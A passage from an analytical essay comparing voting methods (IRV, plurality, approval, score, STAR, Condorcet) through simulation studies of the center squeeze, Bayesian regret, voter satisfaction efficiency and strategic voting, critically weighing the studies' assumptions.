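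### Why bunching hurts IRV and not approval voting

The reversal is easiest to see on a line. If voters follow a standard bell curve around 0 and the candidates are at −1, 0 and 1, the middle candidate is nearest to everyone between −0.5 and 0.5, about 38 percent of voters, and each rival gets about 31 percent. The middle candidate wins under both plurality voting and IRV. If the rivals move in to −0.5 and 0.5, as in the earlier approval example, the middle candidate drops to about 20 percent and loses under both. The switch happens when the rivals are about 0.86 from the center, where each candidate gets a third of first choices.

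The move barely affects approval voting with the above-average rule. With squared distance, every voter still approves the candidate at 0, who stands at the average position of the field. Moving in raises each rival's approval only from about 43 to 47 percent. Hayes attributes this stability to voters supporting about half the candidates, which lets a central candidate win support from voters who are closer to someone else.

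The number of issues matters for a similar reason. Two rivals can surround a candidate on a line, but it takes at least three on a map with two issues and at least five with four issues. Each candidate in Merrill's elections had only four rivals. Plurality voting and IRV accordingly did best with four unrelated issues, where IRV's Condorcet efficiency was 97 percent at a dispersion of 1.0 and 72 percent at 0.5. Correlated issues act more like a smaller number of issues, which makes candidates easier to surround. With two correlated issues, IRV's figures were 78 and 34 percent.

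IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in only two of 181 American elections, a far better record than a Condorcet efficiency of 34 percent. The difference may not be due to dispersion alone, because real candidates also differ in fame, money and competence, and Merrill's did not. Accurate Democracy also cites a reported finding by the economist Nicolaus Tideman that even plurality voting picked the Condorcet winner in 95 percent of three-candidate elections, using rankings built from survey data. I think Merrill's low-dispersion figures show what happens when several similar, equally credible candidates crowd the middle, and I wouldn't use them to predict how often a city's mayoral elections will fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

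### How bad are the misses?

In Merrill's table, approval voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 16 to 26 percent of elections at a dispersion of 1.0, but its social-utility efficiency was at least 96 percent. So when it passed over the Condorcet winner, it usually elected someone whom voters liked about as much on average. Black's method, which always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, had a social-utility efficiency that was hardly better, at 97 to 99 percent.

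IRV's errors hurt voters more than approval voting's did. In the electorate with two correlated issues and a dispersion of 0.5, IRV's social-utility efficiency was 40 percent, compared with 96 percent for approval voting. Plurality voting scored −1 percent, slightly worse than choosing the winner at random.

But these percentages exaggerate the harm when the candidates are close together. Accurate Democracy points out that subtracting the random candidate's score makes the differences between methods look larger, especially when the random candidate is nearly as good as the best one. If utility falls with squared distance, halving every candidate's distance from the centroid cuts the gaps between their utilities to a quarter. A method with 40 percent efficiency in the narrow field therefore loses 60 percent of a gap that is a quarter as large, or 15 percent of the original gap. That is close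 to the 12 percent IRV lost in the wider field, where its efficiency in the same kind of electorate was 88 percent.

IRV elects the wrong candidate far more often in the bunched elections, but its wrong winners there are closer to the center. Calculated the same way, approval voting's loss falls from 4 percent of the original gap to 1 percent, which still leaves it well ahead of IRV.

Approval voting's advantage over IRV in Condorcet efficiency also depends on there being a center. In what Merrill calls a random society, each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent random number, and positions play no part. With five candidates, IRV elected the Condorcet winner 88 percent of the time and approval voting 67 percent. Approval voting still had higher social-utility efficiency, at 90 percent compared with 82 percent for IRV.

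Merrill (1984) called the results for approval voting and IRV "mixed, but generally intermediate", behind Borda, Coombs and Black. In *Making Multicandidate Elections More Democratic* (1988), he recommended approval voting, IRV and the two-round runoff as the most reliable methods, because the methods that did best with honest voters were generally the easiest to manipulate.

Merrill (1985), in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, changed more of the assumptions. Many methods elected the Condorcet winner less often in a polarized society, and more often when voters were unsure where the candidates stood. Uncertainty probably helped because it scatters first choices, so rivals on either side of a centrist capture them less completely. Approval voting and Coombs were the least sensitive to these changes.

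That stability comes partly from the rule voters use to decide whom to approve. Voters who approve every candidate they rate above average adjust their standards to how spread out the candidates are, unlike voters who approve everyone within a fixed distance of their own position.

### Moving the electorate

Averages can't show which candidates a voting method shuts out, but a diagram that the programmer Ka-Ping Yee introduced in 2006 can. To make a Yee diagram, a computer places a fixed set of candidates on a map whose two axes represent issues. It centers a bell-shaped cloud of voters on one point, runs an election, and colors that point with the winner's color. It then repeats this for every other point on the map. The finished diagram shows where public opinion would have to be centered for each candidate to win.

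If a method always elects the candidate nearest the center of the cloud, each candidate's territory is the set of points closer to that candidate than to any other. The borders are straight lines, and every candidate stands inside their own territory. With honest voters, Condorcet methods produce exactly this map. Smith credits the proof to a 1972 paper by Davis, DeGroot and Hinich. The key step is that the center of the cloud is on the nearer candidate's side of the line halfway between two candidates, and in a symmetric cloud that side holds more than half the voters.

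Yee's *Comparison of Voting Methods* introduces the idea by sliding a hump of voters along a line, from left to right past three candidates. To do the same numerically, we again put the candidates at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and let the voters follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 whose center can be anywhere on the line. Ideally, the middle candidate would win whenever that center is between −0.25 and 0.25. In the table, voters rate candidates by squared distance for methods that need ratings.

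| Method | The middle candidate wins when the electorate's center is |
|---|---|
| Condorcet | between −0.25 and 0.25 |
| Plurality | nowhere |
| IRV | nowhere |
| Approval, everyone within 1 unit | between −0.25 and 0.25 |
| Approval, everyone above average | anywhere |
| Score, common scale | between −0.25 and 0.25 |
| Score, normalized | between about −0.7 and 0.7 |

Plurality voting and IRV never elect the middle candidate, even when public opinion is centered exactly on that candidate. Approval voting with the above-average rule can elect the middle candidate even when most voters prefer someone else. If the electorate is centered at 1, for example, about 77 percent of voters prefer the candidate at 0.5 to the middle candidate at 0. The middle candidate still wins, because everyone approves of that candidate and only about 82 percent approve of the one at 0.5.

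Normalized scores also help the middle candidate too much here, because they give extra weight to voters in the middle of the candidate field. Three evenly spaced candidates on a line are a harsh test, and the above-average rule wouldn't have the same effect if voters rated candidates by plain distance. But each error goes in the same direction as on larger maps.

### Fourteen candidates on a map

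*IRV (Instant Runoff Voting) favors "extremists" over "centrists"*, a page on the same website as the 100-voter center squeeze example, shows four Yee diagrams for IRV, each with 14 randomly placed candidates. Usually about seven of the 14 could not win anywhere on the map, even where public opinion was centered exactly on them, and these tended to be the seven nearest the middle. IRV picked someone other than the Condorcet winner at roughly a quarter of the points.

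The page's next simulation narrowed the map to a strip, to resemble left-right politics, and used five candidates instead of 14. Only about 10 percent of candidates were shut out, and they again tended to be centrists. Because the number of candidates and the shape of the map both changed, we can't tell which made the difference.

The settings used for these maps are unfavorable to IRV. The candidates come from a square 150 units wide, so their positions have a standard deviation of about 43 along each axis, compared with 70 for the voters. The relative dispersion is therefore about 0.6, close to that in Merrill's bunched elections, and there are almost three times as many candidates. The diagram also gives equal weight to every position of public opinion, including those near the corners where no candidate stands, so a quarter of its points does not represent a quarter of real elections.

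On IRV's maps, some candidates' territories are also split into separate pieces, and some candidates stand outside their own territory. On one of Smith's maps with only three candidates, a candidate can lose because public opinion moved toward them. Smith finds that plurality voting is even worse for centrists. On a map with 14 candidates, it left all the centrists without any territory.

Approval voting's results depend on the threshold, as they did on the line. With approval radii drawn at random, the map is ideal, but the above-average rule favors central candidates too much. On the 14-candidate map, Smith found that seven candidates lost all their territory, including six of the eight "outsiders" away from the middle. IRV also shut out seven candidates, but it worked against those near the middle.

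This counts against the claim that approval voting favors centrists because it represents the electorate well. An electorate centered on one of those outsiders should be able to elect that outsider, but with the above-average rule it sometimes can't. A lean toward the middle of the candidate field helps only when the public is in the middle of that field too.

Of the three alternatives to plurality voting, score voting came closest to the ideal when voters normalized honestly. On the same 14-candidate map, the borders were slightly distorted and one candidate stood just outside their own territory. The distortion disappeared if voters didn't normalize, or if Smith added a terrible candidate very far away, because nearly all voters would then have the same bottom to their scale and so nearly the same weight.

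In another of Smith's experiments, six near-copies surround one of two candidates. Under plurality voting, the copies split their side's vote, and the other candidate wins much of their territory. Under IRV, the other candidate's territory stays the same size. But IRV favors the outer copies, so it can protect a political side from vote splitting and still choose badly within it. Approval voting with the above-average rule favors the inner copies.

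Yee's leaflet concludes from the pictures that plurality voting and IRV favor extremists, while approval and Condorcet voting favor moderates. "Extremists" is too strong a word for the plurality and IRV winners on these maps, who are usually the outer candidates in a field that is more moderate than the public. Many of them would look fairly ordinary to voters. A second programmer independently recreated Yee's diagrams on the site *Elections On The Plane*, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the patterns.

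### Newer simulations

Cawlfield's *What is the center-squeeze effect?* simplifies the model to one issue. Voters and candidates are spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the relative dispersion is 1, and each election has 100,000 voters. Honest voters rank candidates by distance. The study covers plurality, IRV, Condorcet voting, two versions of approval voting, and STAR, which uses scores to pick two finalists and then elects the one more voters scored higher. It does not cover ordinary score voting.

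The even spread allows an exact benchmark. If a candidate stands at x, the chance that one rival is further from the center is 1 − |x|. With N candidates, the chance that all the rivals are further out is:

(1 − |x|)^(N − 1)

In a five-candidate race, a candidate at 0.5 should therefore win one time in 16, and a candidate at exactly 0 should always win. Cawlfield compares each method's winners with this curve.

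Under IRV with five candidates, candidates at the very center won just under 40 percent of the time, when they should have won every time. Some candidates further out won almost four times as often as they should have. Cawlfield reports a bias of 30 to 40 percent against centrists even with three candidates. Plurality voting did far worse as the number of candidates grew.

Beyond about 0.75 on either side, IRV's results matched the ideal curve. Cawlfield couldn't fully explain why, but the theorem by Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg does. On this scale, their exclusion zone runs from −2/3 to 2/3. IRV can elect someone outside the zone only if no candidate is inside it, and then it elects the candidate closest to the center, who is also the ideal winner. So the two curves must coincide beyond two-thirds, and all of IRV's mistakes happen inside the zone.

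For approval voting, Cawlfield first had voters approve every candidate closer than the halfway point between their nearest and furthest candidates. The results were about 10 percent off the ideal at worst, and they didn't get steadily worse with more candidates. A second version, in which voters placed the cutoff between the candidates with a real chance, also stayed close to the ideal. This is good evidence that approval voting can avoid the center squeeze even without the bunched candidates and correlated issues of the older studies. But the halfway rule again adapts the threshold to the field, and the electorate is perfectly symmetrical, so a lean toward the middle of the field would rarely make the results worse.

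Real electorates are more clustered. Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) based their simulated voters on the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, written for the research company Mathematica, they simulated more than half a million US Senate elections under eight voting rules. They varied the number of candidates, the type of primary, the degree of polarization, the strength of party loyalty, and how many candidates voters ranked. They checked whether the winners were centrist, representative and preferred by a majority, and how well each rule resisted spoilers.

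Plurality voting and IRV came last on every measure. Condorcet methods clearly beat the others and differed little among themselves. Copeland's method, a Condorcet method that ranks candidates by their wins minus their losses in two-way contests, was the only rule under which spoilers never occurred. The weakness of plurality voting and IRV persists with voters drawn from survey data and with incomplete ballots, so it isn't just a result of assuming that voters' views follow a bell curve.

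The study offers much less support for approval or score voting than for Condorcet methods. Of the eight rules, Zhang and colleagues name only plurality, IRV and Copeland in their key findings. A poor result for IRV isn't evidence for every rival reform, and the clear winners were Condorcet methods, which use rankings. Zhang and colleagues also warn that people may doubt the legitimacy of a winner who trails in first choices, a risk for any method that elects centrists with few first-choice votes. The simulated voters and candidates don't act strategically, and Zhang and colleagues say a more realistic model should add strategy and ballot errors, among other things.

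## In simulations, how satisfied are voters with the winner?

The candidate closest to the center isn't always the one who would satisfy voters most. A simulation assigns every voter a utility for every candidate, so it can calculate how good each result is for the whole electorate. Merrill's social-utility efficiency, Bayesian regret, and voter satisfaction efficiency all use utilities this way.

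### Computing Bayesian regret

The Bayesian regret of a voting method is the average total utility lost because the method didn't elect the best candidate. Smith estimates it in five steps:

1. Give each simulated voter a utility for each candidate.
2. Turn those utilities into honest or strategic ballots.
3. Count the ballots and find the winner.
4. Subtract the winner's total utility from the highest total of any candidate.
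5. Repeat with new voters and candidates many times, and average the results.

The nine voters from the first example can serve as one simulated election. If utility is 10 minus distance, the totals are again 56 for A, 60 for B and 52 for C. Plurality voting elects A, so its regret is 4. IRV elects C, so its regret is 8. Approval and score voting elect B, so their regret is 0. Choosing the winner at random would give an average regret of 4, so IRV does worse than chance in this election.

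Suppose that in a second election all four methods elect the best candidate, while drawing lots has an average regret of 6. Over the two elections, average regret is 2 for plurality voting, 4 for IRV, 0 for approval and score voting, and 5 for drawing lots. Each of Smith's figures is an average over at least 666,666 elections.

### Smith's study of 2000

Smith compared 30 combinations of voting method and voter behavior. Thirteen were strategic versions of other methods on the list, and a few, such as electing the worst candidate, were included only for comparison. The elections had 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates, and Smith generated utilities in six ways, for a total of 144 settings. Smith's later summaries cite 720 settings, but the paper documents only these 144 and some reruns with uninformed voters.

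Score voting had the lowest regret in every setting, both when all voters were honest and when all were strategic. It tied for lowest in the quarter of settings with two candidates, because every serious method elected the same one. The table shows regret with five candidates in two of the settings, random-utility elections with 20 voters and two-issue elections with 50.

| | Random utilities, honest | Random utilities, strategic | Two issues, honest | Two issues, strategic |
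|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.049 | 0.316 | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| Approval | 0.206 | 0.316 | 0.165 | 0.231 |
| Condorcet | 0.222 | 0.863 | 0.146 | 0.590 |
| IRV | 0.323 | 0.915 | 0.238 | 0.611 |
| Plurality | 0.486 | 0.915 | 0.379 | 0.611 |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 1.502 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

Honest approval voters used the above-average rule. Score and approval voting have the same strategic figures because Smith's strategic score voters give every candidate either the minimum or the maximum score. The study therefore supports the two methods equally when voters are strategic.

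The random-utility elections, like Merrill's random society, have no left, right or center. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the candidates are almost equally good. A total regret of 1.5 among 20 voters is only 0.075 per voter. This setting tests whether a method can detect small differences in total utility, which has little to do with centrism.

The two-issue setting doesn't use distance either, though it sounds more like politics. Each voter and candidate has a position from −1 to 1 on each issue. To get a voter's utility from a candidate, Smith multiplies their positions on each issue, adds up the products, and adds a random number. On one issue, ignoring the random number, a voter at 0.2 gets a utility of 0.04 from a candidate at 0.2 and 0.18 from a candidate at 0.9, so the voter prefers the candidate further from the center.

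If n voters have an average position of m, a candidate at x has a total utility of nxm, apart from the random numbers. When m is positive, even if it is only 0.1, the candidate with the largest x is best. Score voting's low regret in this setting is evidence that it elects the candidate with the highest total utility, but since that candidate may be the most extreme one, it isn't evidence that score voting elects centrists.

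The figures for strategic voters depend on how Smith models polls, which always name the same two candidates as frontrunners, regardless of how good they are. Under plurality voting, strategic voters choose the frontrunner they prefer. Under IRV, they rank that frontrunner first and the other last. Under both methods, the winner is whichever of these two arbitrary candidates most voters prefer. Smith also tested a majority vote between two random candidates, and its regret in the two-issue setting was 0.610, almost the same as the 0.611 for strategic plurality voting and IRV. Score and approval voters can also support other candidates they like, so a better candidate can still win.

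Real polls usually reflect some of voters' opinions of the candidates, so the frontrunners should be better than a random pair. Smith's figures therefore probably exaggerate how much strategic voting worsens results under plurality voting and IRV.

The comparisons also assume that voters are equally strategic under every method. If they were honest under IRV but strategic under score voting, the two methods would almost tie in the table, at 0.238 for IRV and 0.231 for score voting with two issues. Honest Condorcet voting would beat strategic score voting, by 0.146 to 0.231. Smith acknowledges this possibility but thinks it would require Condorcet voters to be deluded about their best strategy.

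### Left, middle and right

In 2006, Smith studied the left-middle-right model, a setting closer to the center squeeze. Left is at −1, Right is at +1, and Middle is at one of five positions between them. The 23 voters are in four groups: leftists, rightists, and two groups of centrists who like Middle best but disagree about whether Left or Right is second best. Each group has at least one voter, so there are 1,540 ways to divide the electorate.

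Smith combined these with the five positions for Middle, nine values for how much centrists like their second choice, and nine combinations of curves for how leftists and rightists rate Middle. The curves are the same three as in the two-camp example. Smith's program ran all 1,540 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 623,700 scenarios.

Average regret was 2.03 for near-honest score voting, 10.90 for Condorcet voting, 15.60 for runoff voting (the same as IRV in this model), 18.04 for approval voting and 27.67 for plurality voting. Drawing lots would have a regret of 39.67.

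Approval voting did worse than IRV and had almost nine times the regret of score voting. This result counts against using simulations of score voting as evidence for approval voting.

Approval voting can fail here. Suppose there are 20 leftists and one voter in each of the other groups. Middle stands at −1/3, and utility falls linearly with distance. The leftists give Left 100 and Middle about 67, so they approve both. The centrists also approve Middle, who wins with 22 approvals to at most 21 for Left. But Left is the favorite of 20 of the 23 voters and has a total utility of over 2,000, versus about 1,567 for Middle. Plurality voting, IRV and score voting all elect Left.

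In this model, Left cannot win under approval voting if the leftists approve Middle, because everyone who approves Left also approves Middle, and at least one centrist approves Middle but not Left. The example is the reverse of a center squeeze, since approval voting elects a middle candidate whom most voters like much less than their favorite.

Approval voting elected a better candidate than IRV in 85,481 scenarios and a worse one in 79,052, but it had higher average regret because it lost more utility when it did worse than it gained when it did better. Smith counts each scenario once, but real elections may resemble some scenarios far more often than others.

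Smith also tried an electorate whose ballots were halfway between near-honest scores and approval votes. Regret was 1.94, slightly lower than with near-honest scores alone. Smith hadn't expected this and suggests it may be a quirk of the model.

### Voter satisfaction efficiency

Regret depends on the units of utility, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. The statistician Jameson Quinn uses a percentage called voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE), which the Center for Election Science defines as:

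VSE = 1 − (the method's regret / a random winner's regret)

In the two-election example, plurality voting scores 60 percent and IRV scores 20 percent. VSE is a new name for Merrill's social-utility efficiency, and *Election Simulator 3000*, a software library on PyPI, treats the two terms as synonyms.

Converting Smith's regrets to VSE puts the two studies on the same scale. The first four rows come from the five-candidate elections in the earlier table.

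| | Score | Approval | Condorcet | IRV | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random utilities, honest | 97% | 86% | 85% | 78% | 68% |
| Random utilities, strategic | 79% | 79% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Two issues, honest | 95% | 84% | 85% | 76% | 62% |
| Two issues, strategic | 77% | 77% | 41% | 39% | 39% |
| Left-middle-right, honest or nearly so | 95% | 55% | 73% | 61% | 30% |

Quinn's own simulations in 2017 gave plurality voting and IRV higher scores. Equal Vote, a group that promotes STAR voting, reports on its page *Election Accuracy* that plurality voting scored 71 to 86 percent, depending on how strategic the voters were, and IRV scored 80 to 91 percent. STAR, which adds a runoff to score voting, scored about 91 to 98 percent.

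VSE measures how much of the possible gain over a random winner a method achieves. Equal Vote misreads IRV's score of 80 to 91 percent as how often it elects the correct winner. A method could elect the second-best candidate every time and still score 95 percent if the best two were nearly equal.

The low end of IRV's range may also be too low. In *Simplified VSE graph* (Quinn and Smith, 2017), an online discussion, Quinn explained that the simulated IRV strategy suits a lone strategic voter. If everyone uses the strategy, it can elect the least popular of the candidates who could beat the honest winner. Quinn thought people were unlikely to vote that way.

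Quinn's main voter model creates a set of issues of declining importance and sorts them into groups, which might correspond to social issues or foreign policy. Within each group of issues, it sorts voters into clusters with similar opinions, so two people can agree on social issues but not on foreign policy. Some clusters care more than others about a given group of issues. Quinn wanted to avoid both the near-ties that random utilities produce and electorates whose opinions follow a bell curve, where Condorcet cycles almost never occur.

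Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, used a version of this model with six candidates and 10,000 electorates. They compared plurality voting, IRV, approval voting, STAR, a Condorcet method, and versions of plurality and approval voting with a runoff. STAR and the Condorcet method had the highest VSE. Approval voting also did well when voters behaved in the way that suited it best. The study didn't test ordinary score voting, so STAR's success is only indirect evidence for score voting.

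Their honest approval voters were pickier than Smith's, approving only candidates they rated at least 40 percent of the way from an average candidate to their favorite. A voter who rated the average candidate 50 and their favorite 100 would approve only candidates rated 70 or higher.

Other voters took account of a simulated poll with a typical error of 5 percentage points. Under approval voting, they approved every candidate whose utility to them was above the average for all candidates, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. VSE rose under every method where voters had a reason to use the poll. In Smith's simulations, by contrast, every method did better with honest voters, as the writer William Poundstone notes in a passage quoted in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*. Differences in the simulated polls probably explain much of this contrast, since Smith's contain no information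 about which candidates are good, while those of Wolk and colleagues measure real support.

A newer simulator gives a similar result. In *A Satisficing Voter Model*, eigentaylor adapts Quinn's strategies and finds that approval, score, STAR and Condorcet voting all become nearly optimal with strategic voters under ideal conditions, but warns that this could be a bug.

Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR, and the paper discloses this. But Quinn's early simulations came before most of that campaign, and Quinn had expected them to favor methods based on median ratings instead.

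### Measuring distance instead

Mukherjee's Electoral Systems Simulator evaluates winners by their distance from the voters' geometric median, so it doesn't compare candidates' total utilities. Its eight scenarios include a consensus electorate, a polarized one, a fragmented one, one with a dominant party, and several two-party systems with primaries. Each has 5,000 or 6,000 voters and five to eight candidates.

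Score voting, Condorcet voting and the Borda count elected equally central winners in three scenarios. On a map one unit wide, their winners were 0.049 from the geometric median in the consensus scenario, 0.042 in the skewed scenario and 0.096 in the dominant-party scenario, where plurality voting did about as well.

The polarized scenario has 55 percent of voters in one cluster and 45 percent in the other, with a centrist candidate between them. Plurality voting, IRV and the two-round runoff all elected a candidate from the larger cluster, 0.232 from the geometric median. The best standard method elected a winner within 0.028 of the median. Approval voting also elected a candidate from the larger cluster, because that cluster's candidates got enough approvals to win.

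Mukherjee's approval rule makes that failure more likely. Each voter approves every candidate whose distance from them is at most a fixed multiple of the distance to their favorite. If the multiple were 2, a voter 0.02 from their favorite would approve only candidates within 0.04, while a voter 0.2 away would approve candidates within 0.4. So when each cluster has a candidate in its middle, many voters won't approve a compromise candidate. If voters instead approved everyone within a fixed distance, the centrist might have won.

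IRV did best in one scenario, where a dominant left-wing party faces a smaller rival. IRV's winner was only 0.013 from the geometric median. Mukherjee attributes this to where the candidates happened to stand. Chance positioning may have affected other results too, since each scenario has only one set of candidates. Mukherjee reran each scenario 200 times with new voters and got the same ranking of methods, but kept the candidates' positions the same.

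### Is score voting's success built in?

If voters write their utilities on the ballot in common units, score voting has no regret by definition, so honest score voting should be expected to have low regret in simulations. Using regret to judge score voting is open to the same criticism that Smith makes of Condorcet efficiency, that the measure is "intentionally contrived" to make Condorcet methods look best.

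The table illustrates the problem with each method's regret in the nine-voter election under three utility curves. Each voter ranks the candidates the same way under all three and always approves those within 4 points, so under every curve plurality voting elects A, IRV elects C and approval voting elects B.

| Utility at distance d | Plurality | IRV | Approval | Score, common scale | Score, normalized |
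|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − d | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 − d²/10 | 12.8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10 − d)²/10 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

When voters use a common scale, score voting has zero regret under every curve because it always elects the candidate with the highest total utility. Under the last curve, that candidate is A, whom plurality voting also elects.

Smith's 2000 study avoids this perfect match because its honest voters normalize their scores. In the last row of the table, normalized score voting elects B, because normalizing gives extra weight to the two voters at 6. In Smith's two-candidate elections, normalized score voting is the same as majority voting, so both have a VSE of about 81 percent with 20 voters and random utilities. Both elect a candidate whom 51 percent of voters slightly prefer, even if the other 49 percent strongly prefer the opponent.

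But normalizing doesn't distort Smith's results much when there are more candidates. If a voter's utilities for five candidates are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Most voters therefore have similar amounts at stake, and normalized scores stay close to real utilities. An electorate where one large group cared far more than another would be a harder test.

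The objection applies more strongly to the 2006 study, because fully honest score voting would produce zero regret in that model. Partly to avoid that result, Smith made centrists exaggerate their support for or opposition to their second choice. Leftists and rightists still reported their exact utilities, so much of score voting's advantage over approval voting and IRV in that study comes from the set-up.

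Simulations with strategic voters are a better test of score voting, because these voters' ballots no longer report their utilities. Score voting still had far less regret than plurality voting or IRV in the 2000 study, though the arbitrary choice of frontrunners weakens that comparison. Score voting may also attract more strategic voting than IRV does. In the simulations in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013), IRV was the least vulnerable to strategic voting of eight methods, while approval and score voting were among the most vulnerable.

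Critics also worry that one side might vote more strategically than the other. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* gives the example of George W. Bush's supporters being more strategic than Al Gore's. According to the page, score voting still had lower regret than IRV and Condorcet methods in simulations that mixed honest and strategic voters. These results counter the claim that score voting works only when everyone votes alike, but regret is still a measure based on total utility.

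Smith also simulated uninformed voters, after Brams doubted that score voting would work well with people who know little about politics. He added random errors to voters' estimates of each candidate's utility to them, then judged the winner by the true utilities. In the most extreme runs, the errors were more than three times as large as the real variation between candidates.

| Four candidates, 200 honest voters, random utilities | Regret when informed | Regret when uninformed | VSE when informed | VSE when uninformed |
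|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.215 | 3.123 | 95% | 26% |
| Plurality | 1.259 | 3.388 | 70% | 20% |

When voters were uninformed, score voting still did best, followed by approval voting and IRV, with VSEs of about 24 and 22 percent, and then plurality voting. But informed voters using plurality voting chose much better candidates than uninformed voters using score voting.

These errors were also independent, so one voter's mistakes tended to cancel out another's. If a misleading advertisement makes millions of people overrate the same candidate, adding up their scores won't remove the error. Smith argues that shared errors would make results worse without changing how the methods rank, but these simulations didn't test that.

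A theorem supports score voting without relying on simulations. *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting* (2009) considers three candidates whose utilities are independent draws from a bell curve. In that setting, the best possible ranked method is the Borda count. Approval voting has at most as much regret as the Borda count, and score voting has less, whether voters are honest, strategic or a mixture. So score voting's advantage there can't be explained by Smith leaving out a better ranked method. But the theorem still uses regret, and its random utilities contain no political center.

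The replies show that score voting can elect candidates with high total utility even when ballots don't accurately list voters' utilities, though they can't show that total utility is the right goal. The Center for Election Science argues that people needn't be strict utilitarians to use VSE because, all else being equal, more satisfaction is better than less. But all else isn't equal when the candidate with the highest total utility would lose a majority vote.

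### Results that depend on the utility model

Score voting had the lowest regret under every utility model in Smith's studies, although the objection explains part of that consistency. Approval voting's rank varied much more. With honest voters, it narrowly beat Condorcet voting when utilities were random and narrowly lost to it when there were two issues. It beat IRV in both settings but lost to it in the left-middle-right study.

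Wolk and colleagues reran their simulations with random utilities, with voters whose views followed a bell curve on two and three issues, and with three, nine and twelve candidates. They also varied the accuracy of the polls and how willing voters were to approve candidates in them. The results stayed broadly similar, which is good evidence that the lead of STAR and Condorcet voting over plurality voting doesn't depend on one unusual set of voters.

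The size of any advantage over IRV also depends on how often the model produces a center squeeze. In Quinn's 2017 simulations, about 9 percent of elections had one. In almost half, the Condorcet winner also had the most first choices, so any reasonable method should do well. Quinn reported results separately for each type of election because a different voter model mostly changes how common each type is. In real American IRV elections, the Condorcet winner has rarely lost. If center squeezes are rarer in practice than in the simulations, switching from IRV will raise average satisfaction by less than the simulations predict.

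## What happens when voters vote strategically?

Most of the voters so far have filled in their ballots honestly. Strategic voters choose whichever ballot is most likely to get them a winner they prefer, even if it misstates their opinions. As Green-Armytage recounts, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that every practical method for filling a single office sometimes rewards insincere voting. Under score voting, the best strategy is usually to give some candidates the top score and everyone else the bottom score, which turns score voting into approval voting.

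### The chance of breaking a tie

One ballot can change the winner only if two candidates would otherwise be tied, or nearly tied, for first place. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance of such a close race between candidates i and j. The voter gets utility uᵢ if i wins, and gives i a score of sᵢ. In a large electorate, scoring i ten points above j is about twice as likely to tip their race as scoring i five points above j, because it can overturn twice as many margins. The voter's expected gain is therefore proportional to:

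Sum of pᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ) over all pairs of candidates

Grouping the terms by candidate gives:

Sum of sᵢRᵢ over all candidates, where Rᵢ is the sum of pᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ) over i's rivals

Rᵢ is the value to the voter of giving candidate i one more point. It doesn't depend on how many points i already has, so if one point helps, ten points help ten times as much. The voter should give i the top score if Rᵢ is positive and the bottom score if it is negative.

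Weber gives the example of a voter with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for three candidates. The voter thinks a close race has a 70 percent chance of being between the first and second candidates, 20 percent between the first and third, and 10 percent between the second and third. For the second candidate, R is 0.7 × (5 − 10) + 0.1 × (5 − 0) = −3. An honest voter might give this candidate 5 points out of 10, but a strategic voter gives 0. If we swap the 70 and 10 percent chances, R becomes 3 and the strategic voter gives the candidate 10 points.

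If all close races are equally likely, Rᵢ is positive for exactly the candidates the voter likes better than average. The above-average rule is therefore the best strategy for someone who knows nothing about the race. Whatever the probabilities, Rᵢ is never negative for the voter's favorite, so supporting a favorite as strongly as possible is always safe. This isn't true under plurality voting or IRV. In Burlington's IRV election, some of Wright's supporters would have done better to rank Montroll first.

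A middling score can still be the best choice in a small electorate. Suppose a committee member likes A best and C least, and gives A 10 points and C 0. The member knows that the other members' totals for A, B and C are either 91, 95 and 100 or 80, 96 and 100. In the first case, A wins as long as this member gives B no more than 5 points. In the second, A can't win, and B needs at least 5 points to beat C. Giving B exactly 5 points is best in both cases. Voters in a large electorate never know the totals this precisely.

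With four or more candidates, a strategic voter may approve one candidate but not another they like better. If the only possible close races are between a voter's first and second choices and between the third and fourth, the voter should approve the first and third. Weber shows that this can't happen if any two candidates' relative chances of being in a close race with a third don't depend on who the third is. Some voters want their ballot to express an opinion, and they may care more about giving a candidate an honest 5 than about a tiny chance of changing the result.

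When score voters use only the top and bottom scores, their ballots no longer record how far they are from each candidate, so the proof that the candidate nearest the centroid wins doesn't apply. The winner then depends on where strategic voters draw the line between approval and disapproval.

### The leader rule

Most voters wouldn't do the arithmetic needed to work out every R. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) shows that under certain assumptions they need to know only which two candidates are likely to come first and second. They should approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. The published version of the paper, *The Leader Rule* (2009), is named after this strategy.

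In Laslier's model, voters know what share of the electorate intends to approve each candidate, but each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. These errors make ties possible. Ties are extremely rare in a large electorate, but some are far rarer than others. A trailing candidate's most likely tie for first place is with the leader, and the leader's is with the runner-up. As the electorate grows, these ties become so much more likely than the others that voters can ignore the rest.

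In the 100-voter center squeeze, all of Left's and Right's supporters ranked Center second, while 22 of Center's supporters preferred Left to Right and 10 preferred Right to Left. Suppose the first poll counts only first choices, and voters then apply the leader rule to each new poll.

| | Center | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 32 | 33 | 35 |
| Second poll | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| Third poll | 67 | 33 | 35 |
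| Fourth poll and after | 65 | 33 | 35 |

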